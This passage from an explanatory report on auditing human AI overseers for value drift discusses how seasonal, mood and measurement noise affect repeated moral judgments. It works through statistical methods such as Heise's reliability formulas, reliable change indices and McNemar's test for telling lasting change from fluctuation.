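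The main doubt is whether the same person's values change with the seasons, since different people answered at different times of year. In a further sample of 24,199 respondents, women were overrepresented in spring, and older and wealthier people in summer and winter. The cycle became statistically significant in that sample only after the researchers adjusted for such differences. That makes uneven sampling a less likely explanation, but people who visit a website about morality in March could differ from those who visit in June in ways nobody recorded.

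The seasonal pattern was absent from the US data in 2019. Canada and Australia had similar cycles, but in the United Kingdom endorsement fell only in summer.

Anxiety follows a similar cycle in the United States, and Hohm and colleagues tested whether it could cause the cycle in these values. In their analysis, self-reported anxiety accounted for less than a tenth of the link between season and the values, and internet searches for anxiety-related words accounted for about a fifth, so most of the cycle remains unexplained.

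### Whether mood explains reversals

Experiments allow a rough test of whether a change in mood explains why people reverse a moral judgment after a week. When people rated the same sacrificial dilemma twice, a week apart, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.66. If nobody's values changed during that week, about 66% of the variance in ratings was stable and 34% came from the occasion.

Suppose, generously, that people spend half their time in the mood that an experiment induced and half in the comparison mood, switching at random. If the mood shifts ratings by *d* standard deviations, each rating lies *d*/2 above or below the person's average, which adds a variance of *d*²/4. Dividing *d*²/4 by 0.34 gives the share of the instability that the mood could explain.

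| Influence | Effect (*d*) | Share of the instability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disgust, average from Landy and Goodwin before correction | 0.11 | 1% |
| Disgust, average from Salvo and colleagues | 0.30 | 7% |
| Cheerful or sad music, active question, from Pastötter and colleagues | 0.50 | 18% |

Even the highest of these estimates explains less than a fifth of the instability, and it assumes that people are always either as cheerful or as sad as the music made participants. Explaining all of the instability would take about 15 independent influences as strong as the higher estimate for disgust, or more than 100 as strong as the lower one.

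This calculation could understate the role of mood because it uses average effects. If amusement made half of people stricter and the other half more lenient by the same amount, the average effect would be zero even though everyone had changed. In the experiment with the active and passive questions, the same mood pushed judgments in opposite directions, and it might also do so across different people or cases. Researchers could test this by putting the same people into the same mood many times and checking whether each person reacts consistently.

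The philosopher Knobe (2024), in *Brief Changes to the Situation Don't Have Much Impact on Judgments*, concludes that people's judgments are stable across temporary changes in their situation. He argues that experiments on room temperature, background music, emotion and reasoning have failed too often for the problem to lie with any one of them. Yet people reverse about one in seven of their judgments of hard dilemmas within a week. Both can be true, because most of the experiments Knobe discusses compare group averages, in which opposite changes cancel out.

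Knobe suggests that emotions may instead shape judgments over many years. That could explain why two people disagree, but not why one person's answers change from one week to the next.

Much of the instability therefore has no identified cause. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein suspect that a good deal of occasion noise comes from the brain, which works slightly differently from one moment to the next even when nothing outside it has changed. That would fit the evidence that people mostly reverse close calls. Overseers wouldn't be aware of this variation, so an auditor can't ask them about it and subtract it from their answers.

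### Influences on one person and influences on everyone

In an audit of a group, the number of people a fluctuation affects at once matters more than its cause. Suppose poor sleep, family arguments and other private influences typically move each overseer's score by one point, up for some and down for others. The average then moves by about 0.1 points across 100 overseers, and by about 0.01 across 10,000. Now suppose a leak of medical records is in the news during the second audit, and everyone becomes half a point stricter about privacy. The average then rises by half a point, however many overseers there are.

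Most occasion noise probably differs from person to person, so it tends to average out in a group audit. Influences that shift the whole group's judgments at once are a bigger problem, because an auditor can mistake their effects for value drift.

The same influence can be private or shared depending on how the auditor schedules the audit. Tiredness is largely private if overseers answer at different points in their working week, but shared if the whole team takes the first audit on a Monday morning and the second on a Friday afternoon. Spreading the sessions at random over a couple of weeks would turn much of the shared effect back into private variation.

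That doesn't work for a season or a major news story, because these last longer than the audit. The best protection is again a comparison group that isn't exposed to AI, lives in the same country and answers in the same weeks. The comparison can still fail if the story matters more to one group. For instance, a scandal at an AI company might affect overseers who work there much more than anyone else.

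### What an auditor should control

The easiest precaution against seasonal effects is to repeat an audit in the same month of the following year, or at least to avoid comparing March with June. It is worth taking even though the evidence for these effects is uncertain. The auditor should also keep a dated list of major news stories that bear on the questions, and write it before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to find a story that seems to explain any change.

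Each overseer should take the audit at about the same time of day in every round, early in a shift or after a break. The auditor should record the time, the hours already worked and the number of cases judged that day, which the company usually has on file. Asking one question about the previous night's sleep would add little work. Because there are so few studies of sleep, the auditor should use the answers only to spot unusual rounds, such as one that followed a week of overtime, and not to adjust anyone's score.

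If a good mood makes people more likely to say yes, the auditor can ask whether the AI system's action was acceptable in half of the cases and whether it was unacceptable in the other half, keeping the wording of each case the same in every round. A cheerful overseer's extra yeses would then raise approval in the first half and lower it in the second.

Smells, drinks, background music and the tidiness of the room are not worth controlling beyond ordinary comfort, because their average effects are small or doubtful and most would differ between overseers anyway. A long mood questionnaire isn't worth the time either, since even a perfect measure of mood would probably remove only a little of the noise. Questioning each overseer on several different days would be a better use of the time, because it averages out individual fluctuations even when their causes are unknown.

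## Telling passing fluctuation from lasting change

An overseer who approves an AI system's action in January and rejects the same action in February may have misread the question, been in an unusual frame of mind on one of the two days, or formed a lasting new view. Only the last of these could be value drift, and an auditor who asks just twice can't tell which happened. Asking a third time helps, because someone whose view has really changed should give the new answer again. In studies that asked people three or more times, most changes seem to have been temporary.

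### Slips, fluctuations and lasting changes

A slip is an answer that doesn't match what the person thinks at that moment. Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, list many causes of slips in interviews for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. People misunderstand the question or lie to hide an unpopular attitude, and interviewers mishear them or record the wrong answer. Someone evenly divided between agreeing and disagreeing may also "flip a mental coin" and say "agree" when the accurate answer is "undecided".

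In a passing fluctuation, an overseer's answer accurately reports a view they hold only temporarily. An overseer who has just read about a leak of medical records may sincerely judge a privacy case more strictly that day and return to their usual view the following week. If the change were lasting, the stricter view would become their usual one.

*The Clinical Use of Difference Scores* splits a test score into a lasting part, a fluctuation and a random error. The difference between two scores is then:

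difference = lasting change + change in fluctuation + change in error

If an overseer's rating rises by two points, the auditor knows the total change but not the size of any of its three parts, because many combinations add up to two.

Correlations across a group have the same problem. The correlation of 0.66 between ratings of the same dilemmas a week apart could mean that nobody's view changed and noise caused all the differences, or that there was no noise and changed views caused them all. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* points out that researchers who calculate a question's reliability from two interviews usually assume that nobody's view changed and nobody remembered their earlier answer. But an auditor looking for value drift can't assume that views stayed the same, because the audit is meant to find out whether they did.

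### What a third occasion adds

When people's answers vary randomly around a fixed tendency, on average half of those who change their answer will change back when asked a third time. Suppose an overseer has an 80% chance of approving a certain action each time they are asked. They are as likely to approve and then reject as to reject and then approve (0.8 × 0.2 = 16% in both cases). The chance of returning to the original answer on the third occasion is 80% after the first sequence and 20% after the second, which averages to 50%. The average is the same for any other fixed tendency, and for a group of people with different tendencies. If changes of view were lasting and there was no noise, almost everyone would keep their new answer.

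For ratings on a scale, the sociologist David Heise published a method in 1969 that uses the three correlations between three occasions. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, explain it and apply it to the General Social Survey. Reliability here means the share of the variance in people's ratings that comes from differences in their underlying views, with noise making up the rest. Stability is the correlation between people's underlying views on two occasions. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between ratings on the first and second occasions, and so on, then:

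*r*₁₂ = reliability × stability from 1 to 2

*r*₂₃ = reliability × stability from 2 to 3

*r*₁₃ = reliability × stability from 1 to 2 × stability from 2 to 3

Noise lowers all three correlations equally, but lasting changes accumulate, so they lower *r*₁₃ the most. Multiplying *r*₁₂ by *r*₂₃ and dividing by *r*₁₃ cancels out both stabilities:

reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ ÷ *r*₁₃

Dividing *r*₁₃ by *r*₂₃ leaves only the stability from the first occasion to the second:

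stability from 1 to 2 = *r*₁₃ ÷ *r*₂₃

In the dilemma study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, the correlation between the first and second weeks (*r*₁₂) averaged 0.66, and the correlation between the second and third (*r*₂₃) averaged 0.74. They did not report the correlation between the first and third weeks (*r*₁₃). If it were 0.62, reliability would be 0.66 × 0.74 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.79, and stability from the first week to the second would be 0.62 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 0.84. About 21% of the variance would then be noise, and people's underlying views would also have changed somewhat relative to one another.

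These results depend heavily on the assumed correlation. With 241 people answering all three times, an observed correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.69.

| Correlation between weeks 1 and 3 | Reliability | Stability, week 1 to 2 | Stability, week 2 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
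| 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.05 |

The last row contains a stability above 1, which is impossible but can come out of the formula by chance. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* also reports that Heise's method can give very imprecise estimates, especially when stability is low. An auditor would need many more than 241 overseers, or many questions, to use the method with confidence.

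### When the formulas go wrong

Even with a very large group, the formulas are correct only under certain assumptions. One is that noise on one occasion is unrelated to noise on another. If someone misreads a case, remembers their answer and repeats it a week later, the mistake will look like part of their underlying view.

The formulas also assume that reliability is the same every time. If it isn't, the correlations of 0.66, 0.74 and 0.62 could come from a group in which nobody's underlying view changed. When views are fixed, the correlation between two weeks is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so reliabilities of 0.55 in the first week, 0.79 in the second and 0.70 in the third would give the same three correlations. People may well answer less precisely in the first week, when the dilemmas and the scale are new to them.

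A fourth occasion would help settle this. If views are fixed, *r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄ equals *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄, however much reliability varies between occasions. If views changed between the second and third occasions, *r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ is smaller than *r*₁₂ × *r*₃₄.

Another assumption is that people's views on the first occasion affect their views on the third only through their views on the second. This assumption fails if someone is pulled away from an old view for a while and then returns to it. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor departures from it can bias the results badly. Hout and Hastings got an extreme result when they applied the method to a question about confidence in the people running the executive branch of the US government. The presidency passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama between the second and third interviews, and there was almost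 no correlation between answers from 2006 and 2010. Because the method divides by that correlation, it gave a reliability of 10, when the maximum is 1.

A stability of 0.84 over one week should also make an auditor suspicious. If views kept changing at that rate, the correlation between people's old and new views would fall below 0.2 within ten weeks. But for nearly all the beliefs and values that Hout and Hastings examined, stability was above 0.80 over two years. They asked different questions, but it is hard to believe that people's views on sacrificial dilemmas change a hundred times faster. If the correlation between the first and third weeks was 0.62, either the first answers were less reliable or some fluctuations lasted longer than a week. Three weekly rounds can't distinguish a month-long change in an overseer's views from a permanent one, so at least one gap between rounds should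 be much longer than any fluctuation the auditor wants to rule out.

Heise's method, like any based on correlations, also misses changes that affect everyone equally. Hout and Hastings report that the share of people with "hardly any" confidence in banks and financial institutions rose from 15% in 2006 to 23% in 2008 and 42% in 2010. The average stability of the answers was still 0.72, because people who had more confidence than others before the financial crisis mostly still did afterwards. The auditor therefore has to check the average answer separately.

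These formulas treat both slips and short fluctuations as noise. An auditor can separate them by asking about the same case twice in one session, since a mood will usually affect both answers and a slip only one. Separating them helps improve a questionnaire but matters less for detecting value drift, because neither is a lasting change.

### Whether changed judgments stayed changed

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong added the third week to find out whether people had changed their judgments for reasons, perhaps after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. Someone who has changed their mind for a reason should normally stick to the new judgment. Instead, people were more likely to change a rating in the third week if they had already changed it between the first two. The odds were 3.1 times higher for any shift in the rating and 4.9 times higher for reversals.

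Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes mostly did not persist, but the odds alone don't show how many people went back. About 12% of all judgments reversed between the second and third weeks. The odds of a reversal were 4.9 times higher for judgments that had already reversed once, which implies that very roughly a third of those reversed again, compared with about 9% of the others. If each person's tendency to judge a dilemma one way or the other were fixed, the figure would be closer to half, or a little less because some people would move to the midpoint. So most of the reversals could be fluctuation, but some may have lasted for at least a week. This calculation is crude because the odds come from a statistical model that already allows for differences between people and between dilemmas.

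Participants' own reports also suggest that reasons played a small part. Almost half (46.5%) had thought about or discussed at least one dilemma outside the study, but only 16% said they had changed their mind as a result. Those who said so and changed at least one rating accounted for 17% of the shifts between the first two weeks and 19% of the reversals, hardly more than their share of the participants. People who reported changing their minds therefore gave different answers about as often as everyone else.

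Self-reports are weak evidence, since people often don't know why they judged as they did. So the researchers also tested whether changes were more common among people who say they are willing to revise their beliefs, who enjoy thinking hard, or who do well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. None of these traits predicted shifts in ratings. People who enjoy thinking hard reversed more judgments and people who did well on the puzzles reversed fewer, but both effects were very weak.

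### Changes in how people weigh the considerations

While the dilemma study tracked single answers, Keswani and colleagues looked for changes in how people decided between kidney patients. As in the smaller kidney studies, they fitted a model to each session's choices and compared the models' predictions, but they counted only agreement beyond what chance would produce.

Agreement was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). This small decline suggests that some people's way of deciding changed during the two weeks, though it may have changed back later. Models fitted to only 60 choices will always differ somewhat, and so will models fitted on a good day and a bad day, but those differences shouldn't depend on whether the sessions were two days apart or ten.

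Some participants came to rely on fewer factors. Keswani and colleagues measured how evenly each model spread its weight over the patients' eight features. Among participants who answered the repeated pairs more consistently than most, the weight became more concentrated from session to session, mainly on the feature that already mattered most to them. They may have tired and taken a shortcut, or making so many choices may have helped them work out what they cared about. The researchers think their data can't distinguish these explanations, because choices alone don't show why someone made them.

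The 153 participants who were inconsistent in both their answers and their models kept using many features, but the importance they gave to each one changed a great deal. The researchers report that this change increased strongly over the sessions (a correlation of 0.74), but their measure adds up the changes from each session to the next, so it can only go up. A more convincing test trained an AI model on one session's choices and used it to predict the same person's later ones. For this group, the error rate rose with the number of choices since training in three of four tests. If their choices had only varied around a fixed pattern, the last session would have been no harder to predict than the next one.

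### Non-attitudes and bad questions

Political scientists met the same puzzle when they asked the same people about public policy every few years and got different answers. In 1964 Philip Converse argued that many people had no real opinion on such questions and made up a new answer each time to satisfy the interviewer. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the inconsistency came mainly from the questions. If a question is vague, or none of the available answers fits what someone thinks, even a person with a firm opinion will answer inconsistently.

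There is evidence for both views. In a 1984 German study described in *Estimation of Reliability and Stability in Single-Indicator Multiple-Wave Models*, people who were very interested in politics gave more reliable answers to most questions about the welfare state and foreign workers, as Converse would predict. In support of the other view, Alwin and Krosnick examined 96 questions from five surveys in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* and found that reliability depended on features of the question, such as the number of possible answers.

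The General Social Survey gives Achen some further support. Using Heise's method, Hout and Hastings found reliabilities between 0.76 and 0.90 for questions about abortion and adult sexual behaviour. For questions about race the average was only 0.52, although few subjects have caused more public argument in the United States. They doubt that people had never thought about race, and suggest that either the questions are poor or the 2008 election, with Obama as a candidate, changed what the questions meant. An overseer may likewise answer inconsistently because they have no view on a case or because the case is badly written. An auditor could rewrite the case and ask again to help find out which.

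### Settled opinions and active updating

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested whether people who change their answers keep the new ones. They used 183 questions that the General Social Survey put to the same adults three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. In what they call active updating, a person starts from their latest view and revises it, so the second answer predicts the third and the first adds nothing. With settled dispositions, a person varies around a fixed baseline, so the first and second answers are equally good predictors of the third. Kiley and Vaisey estimated the following equation for each question:

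predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β measures how predictable the answers are overall, α is a constant, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. Settled dispositions give a φ of 0.5, and active updating brings it closer to 1.

There was no evidence of updating for about 40% of the questions, and φ was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most questions. One of the higher values (0.62) was for whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. On that question, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of these (57%) gave the new answer again in the third. If nobody's view had really changed, about 129 would have done so by chance. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as lasting changes.

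The true number is probably about twice as high. The other 110 people went back to their first answer, and if they did so through random fluctuation, it should have left about another 110 on the new answer. That leaves 37 of the 147 whose change was lasting, or 1.6% of the sample. By this count, lasting change is still rare, and most people who changed their answer were only fluctuating.

More than half of the questions about sex, gender, race, family and civil liberties showed no updating. The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, on which many political leaders changed their position during those years. Some questions about abortion, premarital sex and sex between teenagers also showed updating, though no obvious public event explains it. Only people aged 30 or under seemed to make lasting changes in their views on whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die.

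Vaisey and Kiley (2021) compared the two explanations in a second paper, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, using all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They treated each question in each group of respondents as a separate data set, which gave 536 data sets. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%. The rest were inconclusive.

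These methods could overlook some of the changes that matter most in an audit. Kiley and Vaisey point out that their equation can't detect a shift of the whole population in one direction, because the constant absorbs it. People who really change their minds between every pair of interviews look the same as people whose answers are very noisy. Noise also pulls φ towards 0.5, which makes updating look weaker than it is.

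Other researchers disagree that lasting change is rare. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points to growing evidence, from surveys that followed people for much longer, that people's attitudes and values changed after major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that the two sides reached different conclusions because they asked whether people change rather than how much. An overseer who starts a job working with AI every day may be more like someone going through a major life event than like the average survey respondent, so an auditor shouldn't assume that lasting change is as rare among overseers.

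### Values over several years

Scores that combine many questions about values are fairly stable over years. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* (Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues, 2019) surveyed American adults four times, about a year apart, on matters such as self-interest, materialism and duty to others. About two-thirds of the 864 people who began the study took part in the last round. People's rankings relative to one another were almost as stable for values as for personality traits. On average, participants became a little less materialistic and less self-interested.

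Values may be less settled in early adulthood. *When Friends’ and Society’s Expectations Collide* (Bollich, Hill and colleagues, 2016) used data from male Harvard students in the 1960s who answered the same 16 questions in their first and final years. Each question described a situation in which they could help a friend or follow the rules, such as catching the friend cheating in an exam. The correlation between the two years was 0.53 for what they would do and 0.52 for how obliged they felt to help, after correcting for noise that differs from question to question. On average, the students also became more willing to help the friend.

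Two occasions are too few to show how much of the gap between 0.53 and 1 came from lasting change. A student in an unusually loyal mood would have favoured the friend in many of the 16 cases, and the correction would not have removed that effect. But moods alone are unlikely to have made the whole group more loyal to friends.

People's answers to single questions vary much more than these combined scores do, but the variation doesn't seem to build up much over time. People reversed their answers to general moral statements only slightly more often over two and a half years than they reversed dilemma judgments within a week. If most reversals were lasting changes, there should have been far more of them over the longer period.

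### Whether there is a fixed value to measure

All these methods assume that a person's answers reflect an underlying opinion, obscured by noise. Some researchers think that people instead construct their judgments when asked. An overseer asked about a privacy case would then put a judgment together from whatever comes to mind, rather than recall a stored opinion. Kiley and Vaisey note that inconsistency would then not really be error, since there would be no true opinion for an answer to differ from. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly worry that people whose judgments change arbitrarily seem to have no underlying values that guide them.

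This would be a serious problem for an audit. If people have no values until someone asks, they have no values that could drift, and a change in overseers' answers would only mean that different things had come to mind.

One reply is that someone can construct every answer afresh and still have a stable tendency. If an overseer weighs privacy against safety anew each time, but gives each about the same weight as before, they might approve of a certain action 80% of the time for years. Vaisey and Kiley make the same distinction between a stable tendency and varying answers when they say that settled opinions need not be unchanging.

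In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people changed their answers more often when the two patients in a pair came out nearly equal by the weights that fit their other choices. Answers that reflected nothing stable would also be as likely to flip on one pair as on another. Since people's other choices helped to predict which answers would flip, something stable must connect those choices to the changed answers.

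This only partly answers the objection. The study described every patient by the same eight features, so some of the regularity may come from how the cases were presented. People also weigh numbers of lives differently when they rate acts separately than when they compare them, so a person's tendency may be stable only for a particular kind of question. And the participants whose weights kept changing may largely have made up their judgments as they went along.

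An audit can work without settling what values are, as long as it uses the same form each time and looks for lasting changes in overseers' tendencies. To find those changes, it needs more than one answer from each overseer each time. If an overseer's chance of approving a certain kind of action falls from 80% to 60%, a single question asked before and after the change still has a 56% chance of getting the same answer both times.

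## Calculating how large a change must be to exceed the noise

On a seven-point scale, one overseer's rating of one case has to move by more than three points before an auditor can rule out chance with reasonable confidence. The average rating of 50 overseers has to move by about half a point. Both thresholds are calculated with formulas that use how consistent people's ratings are when nothing is influencing them. The formulas work well when the noise in each answer is independent, but they give thresholds far too low when the same influence affects many answers.

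### One overseer and one case

The calculation starts with the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical distance between one observed score and the person's average score over many repetitions. The review *Structural and Psychometric Properties of Neck Pain Questionnaires Through Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* gives the usual formula:

SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*)

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is SD × √(1 − *r*), where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings across people and *r* is the test-retest correlation. As long as people's views stay the same, 1 − *r* is the share of the variance that is noise. The correlation for sacrificial dilemmas judged a week apart was 0.66. If the SD is 2 points, the SEM is 2 × √0.34 ≈ 1.17 points.

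An auditor compares two ratings, and both contain noise. Because variances add up, the noise in the difference is √2 times as large, or 1.65 points. If the noise follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), it stays within 1.96 standard deviations 95% of the time. The smallest detectable change, the smallest difference that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, is therefore:

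smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM ≈ 3.2 points

Since ratings are whole numbers, an overseer's rating would have to change by four points, such as from 2 to 6, to exceed the noise.

Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, used the same reasoning to decide whether a psychotherapy client had really improved. Their reliable change index divides the change by the noise expected in a difference:

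reliable change index = (second score − first score) ÷ (√2 × SEM)

An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 is unlikely without a real change. In their example, the SD is 7.5, the reliability is 0.80, and a client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5. The expected noise is 4.74 points, so the index is 15 ÷ 4.74 = 3.16, and the client has changed. An overseer who moves from 3 to 6 has an index of 3 ÷ 1.65 = 1.82, which is below 1.96 even though the verdict has crossed the middle of the scale.

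According to *Reliable change criterion calculator*, the first version of the index, published in 1984, left out the √2, and other researchers corrected the formula two years later. Without the √2, the threshold for an overseer would be 2.3 points, and about 17% of unchanged people would exceed it instead of 5%. Researchers disagree about how strict the threshold should be. *Evaluating the responsiveness of the Warwick Edinburgh Mental Well-Being Scale (WEMWBS)* reports proposals from 1 SEM to 2.77 SEM, which is the 1.96 × √2 used here. At 1 SEM, nearly half of unchanged people would exceed the threshold by chance.

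### How far to trust the 3.2 points

The SD of 2 is an assumption, but the sizes of the shifts in the dilemma study support it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report that participants shifted 49% of their ratings, by an average of 1.93 points with a standard deviation of 1.28. Across all ratings, the average squared change is therefore about 0.49 × (1.93² + 1.28²) = 2.63. Its square root is 1.62, close to the 1.65 that the formula gives.

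The same calculation for each dilemma gives a floor of 2.9 points for the surgeon who kills a patient for organs and 3.7 for the poison gas case. The floor is lower, about 2.8 points, for the change from the second week to the third, perhaps because the material was no longer new. Researchers in other fields allow for this. *The effect of acute exercise on objectively measured sleep and cognition* describes testing older adults three times before they exercised and calculating the noise from only the second and third tests, leaving out the first because of practice effects.

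The noise in a single rating also isn't normally distributed, which is a more awkward problem. About half of the ratings didn't change at all, while a few changed a lot. In the surgeon case, 8% of people reversed their judgment, by 4.55 points on average, so probably more than 5% of people exceeded the 2.9-point floor by chance. Jacobson and Truax acknowledge that nobody knew how well their method would work when scores aren't normally distributed. An auditor can avoid assuming a normal distribution by questioning a few hundred uninfluenced people twice and finding the change that only 5% of them exceed. The problem matters less for averages over many people, which are close to normally distributed even when single ratings aren't.

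As with exam essays, extreme first-round ratings tend to move back towards the average. A formula from Jacobson and Truax for estimating a person's true score shows by how much:

estimated true score = *r* × observed score + (1 − *r*) × group average

Suppose the group average is 4 and one overseer gives a 7. The auditor should expect this overseer's next rating to be 0.66 × 7 + 0.34 × 4 ≈ 6, about a point lower, even if the overseer's values haven't changed.

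### Averaging over people

If each overseer's noise is independent of everyone else's, the smallest change in the group's average that exceeds the noise is the individual threshold of 3.23 points divided by the square root of the number of overseers. For 50 overseers, it is 3.23 ÷ √50 ≈ 0.46 points. Halving that would take 200 overseers.

This works only if the same 50 people answer both times. If the auditor questioned a different 50 people in the second round, stable differences between people would count as noise too, and the floor would rise to 0.78 points.

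The auditor can also check how many individuals pass their own threshold. If nobody has changed, about 2.5% should pass it in each direction, so among 200 overseers, roughly five would seem stricter and five more lenient. If 20 seem stricter, chance is a poor explanation, although the auditor can't say which of the 20 really changed.

### Averaging over cases

An auditor assessing one overseer can't average over people, but can average that person's answers over many cases. With 60 cases and independent noise, the person's average would have to change by more than 3.23 ÷ √60 ≈ 0.42 points to exceed the noise.

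The noise probably isn't independent, because one person's answers to related questions tend to rise and fall together. If the noise on any two cases has a correlation of ρ, the floor for the average of *k* cases is:

floor for *k* cases = floor for one case × √((1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) ÷ *k*)

With 60 cases and a correlation of only 0.1, the expression under the root is 6.9 ÷ 60 = 0.115, and the floor is about 1.1 points instead of 0.42. Adding more cases would hardly lower it, because even with infinitely many the floor would be 3.23 × √0.1 ≈ 1.0 points.

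A correlation of 0.1 between the noise in one answer and the noise in another is a plausible guess. The ten-question scale of moral concern allows a rough estimate. Its internal consistency was 0.84, and its correlation with itself five weeks later was 0.61. If nobody's views changed in between, noise shared by all ten questions made up 0.84 − 0.61 = 23% of the variance in the total score, and noise independent to each question made up 1 − 0.84 = 16%. Adding ten answers together multiplies the variance of shared noise by 100 and that of independent noise by only 10. Dividing by those factors gives 0.0023 and 0.016 for a single answer, so the correlation is 0.0023 ÷ (0.0023 + 0.016) ≈ 0.13.

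Spreading the cases over several days works better than adding more. Suppose the overseer judges 60 cases in each round, 15 on each of four days. If the fluctuations are independent from day to day, the change needed to exceed the noise falls from 1.1 to about 0.65 points. Judging 240 cases in a single sitting would lower it only to 1.04.

An auditor can avoid estimating ρ by having uninfluenced people take the whole audit twice. The standard deviation of the changes in their average scores already includes any shared noise within each person, so multiplying it by 1.96 gives the floor. *Reliable change and the reliable change index* says that reliable change can be estimated in many ways, so researchers should say exactly which one they used, and the gap between 0.42 and 1.1 is a good reason to do so.

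### Noise that affects every overseer

With 1,000 overseers and one case, a change has to exceed only about 0.10 points to stand out from private noise. But even an audit this large can't reliably identify very small drift, because it would also flag other shifts that affect everyone. If a seasonal effect or a slight change of wording moved everyone by 0.2 points, the audit would flag it as drift about 97% of the time. The seasonal swing estimated from American questionnaires was about 0.2 standard deviations, which would be 0.4 points on this scale.

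Some versions of the SEM include shared shifts. *Dutch Translation, Cultural Adaption, and Validation of the German Pelvic Floor Questionnaire* adds the variance due to systematic differences between occasions to the remaining variance before taking the square root. This is sensible for one person. For a group, though, only the private part shrinks as the number of people (*n*) grows:

group floor = 1.96 × √2 × √(shared variance + private variance ÷ *n*)

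Researchers often divide the whole individual floor by √*n* anyway. *Minimally important change and smallest detectable change of the OSTRC questionnaire* does this for a questionnaire on sports injuries, using 62 runners who reported no change in how limited they were. The floor was 35 points for one runner and 35 ÷ √62 ≈ 4.5 for the group. The runners' average score had fallen by 7.7 points, which is more than the group floor, even though they had reported no change.

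Very weak shared noise is enough to cause this. If the noise of any two overseers correlates at 0.01, the floor for 1,000 overseers rises from 0.10 to 0.34 points. A correlation that small is practically impossible to measure in advance.

Subtracting the change in a comparison group not exposed to AI removes any shift that affects both groups equally, but it adds that group's own noise. With 1,000 people in each group, the floor rises by a factor of √2, from 0.10 to 0.14. The subtraction is still worthwhile because the shared shift it removes could be several times larger than this increase.

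### Yes-or-no verdicts

Many audits will record approvals and rejections instead of ratings. Drift then appears as an imbalance in the direction of reversals, while their total number measures instability and reveals little about drift. Suppose a group makes 200 judgments twice and reverses 28 of them (14%). If nothing has shifted the group's judgments as a whole, about 14 should change from approval to rejection and about 14 from rejection to approval. If 20 change one way and 8 the other, the total is still 28, but the group has become noticeably stricter or more lenient.

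Net change, the gap between the two directions as a share of all judgments, is more informative. The standard test for it is McNemar's test, which ignores every judgment that stayed the same and asks whether the reversals are split too unevenly to be chance. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the simplest version:

*z* = (reversals one way − reversals the other way) ÷ √(all reversals)

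As with the reliable change index, a value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as more than chance. A split of 19 to 9 gives 10 ÷ √28 = 1.89, which is too small, but a split of 20 to 8 gives 12 ÷ √28 = 2.27. So the smallest net change that counts as more than chance is 12 judgments out of 200, or 6 percentage points.

An exact version of the test treats each reversal as a coin toss and adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the observed one. It gives 8.7% for 19 to 9 and 3.6% for 20 to 8, so the conclusion is the same. In small samples, the choice of version can change the conclusion. Fagerland and colleagues describe 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a transplant. Seven developed it and one recovered. The exact test gives a probability of 7.0%, but the mid-*p* test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 3.9%. Fagerland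 and colleagues recommend against the exact test because it misses too many real changes. The mid-*p* test's false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined.

With more judgments, the threshold falls quickly. If the group makes 2,000 judgments and reverses 280, the difference between the two directions must exceed 1.96 × √280 ≈ 33, so a net change of about 1.6 points suffices. For other audits, an auditor can use:

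smallest net change ≈ 1.96 × √(reversal rate ÷ number of judgments)

Net change can miss drift when overseers move in opposite directions. If half of them became stricter and the other half became more lenient by the same amount, the net change would be zero. The number of reversals would then be the better warning sign, as long as the auditor knows the normal reversal rate for those cases. With 200 judgments and a normal rate of 14%, the auditor would expect 28 reversals, and the total would have to reach about 38 to exceed the noise.

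### Many judgments from each person

McNemar's test treats every judgment as independent, but 200 judgments from 10 overseers contain less information than one judgment from each of 200 overseers. If one overseer is in a strict mood during the second round, several of that person's reversals will be in the same direction.

Suppose each of the 10 overseers judges 20 cases, and the changes in any two of a person's judgments correlate at 0.1. By the formula for correlated cases, the noise in the net change is √(1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 1.7 times as large as the simple test assumes. The threshold therefore rises from 5.2 points to nearly 9, and a split of 20 to 8 would no longer exceed it. The auditor can avoid guessing the correlation by calculating each overseer's net change and testing whether the average of those ten numbers differs from zero. With only ten people, this test needs a somewhat higher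 multiplier than 1.96.

### Personal baselines

A threshold based on the average person can be badly wrong for a particular overseer. In the larger of the two 2024 kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues found that individual stability on the close calls ranged from 50%, which is chance level, to 100%. After they used a statistical model to account for how close each decision was for that person, the remaining variance between people was 0.011, compared with 0.007 for the other unexplained variance.

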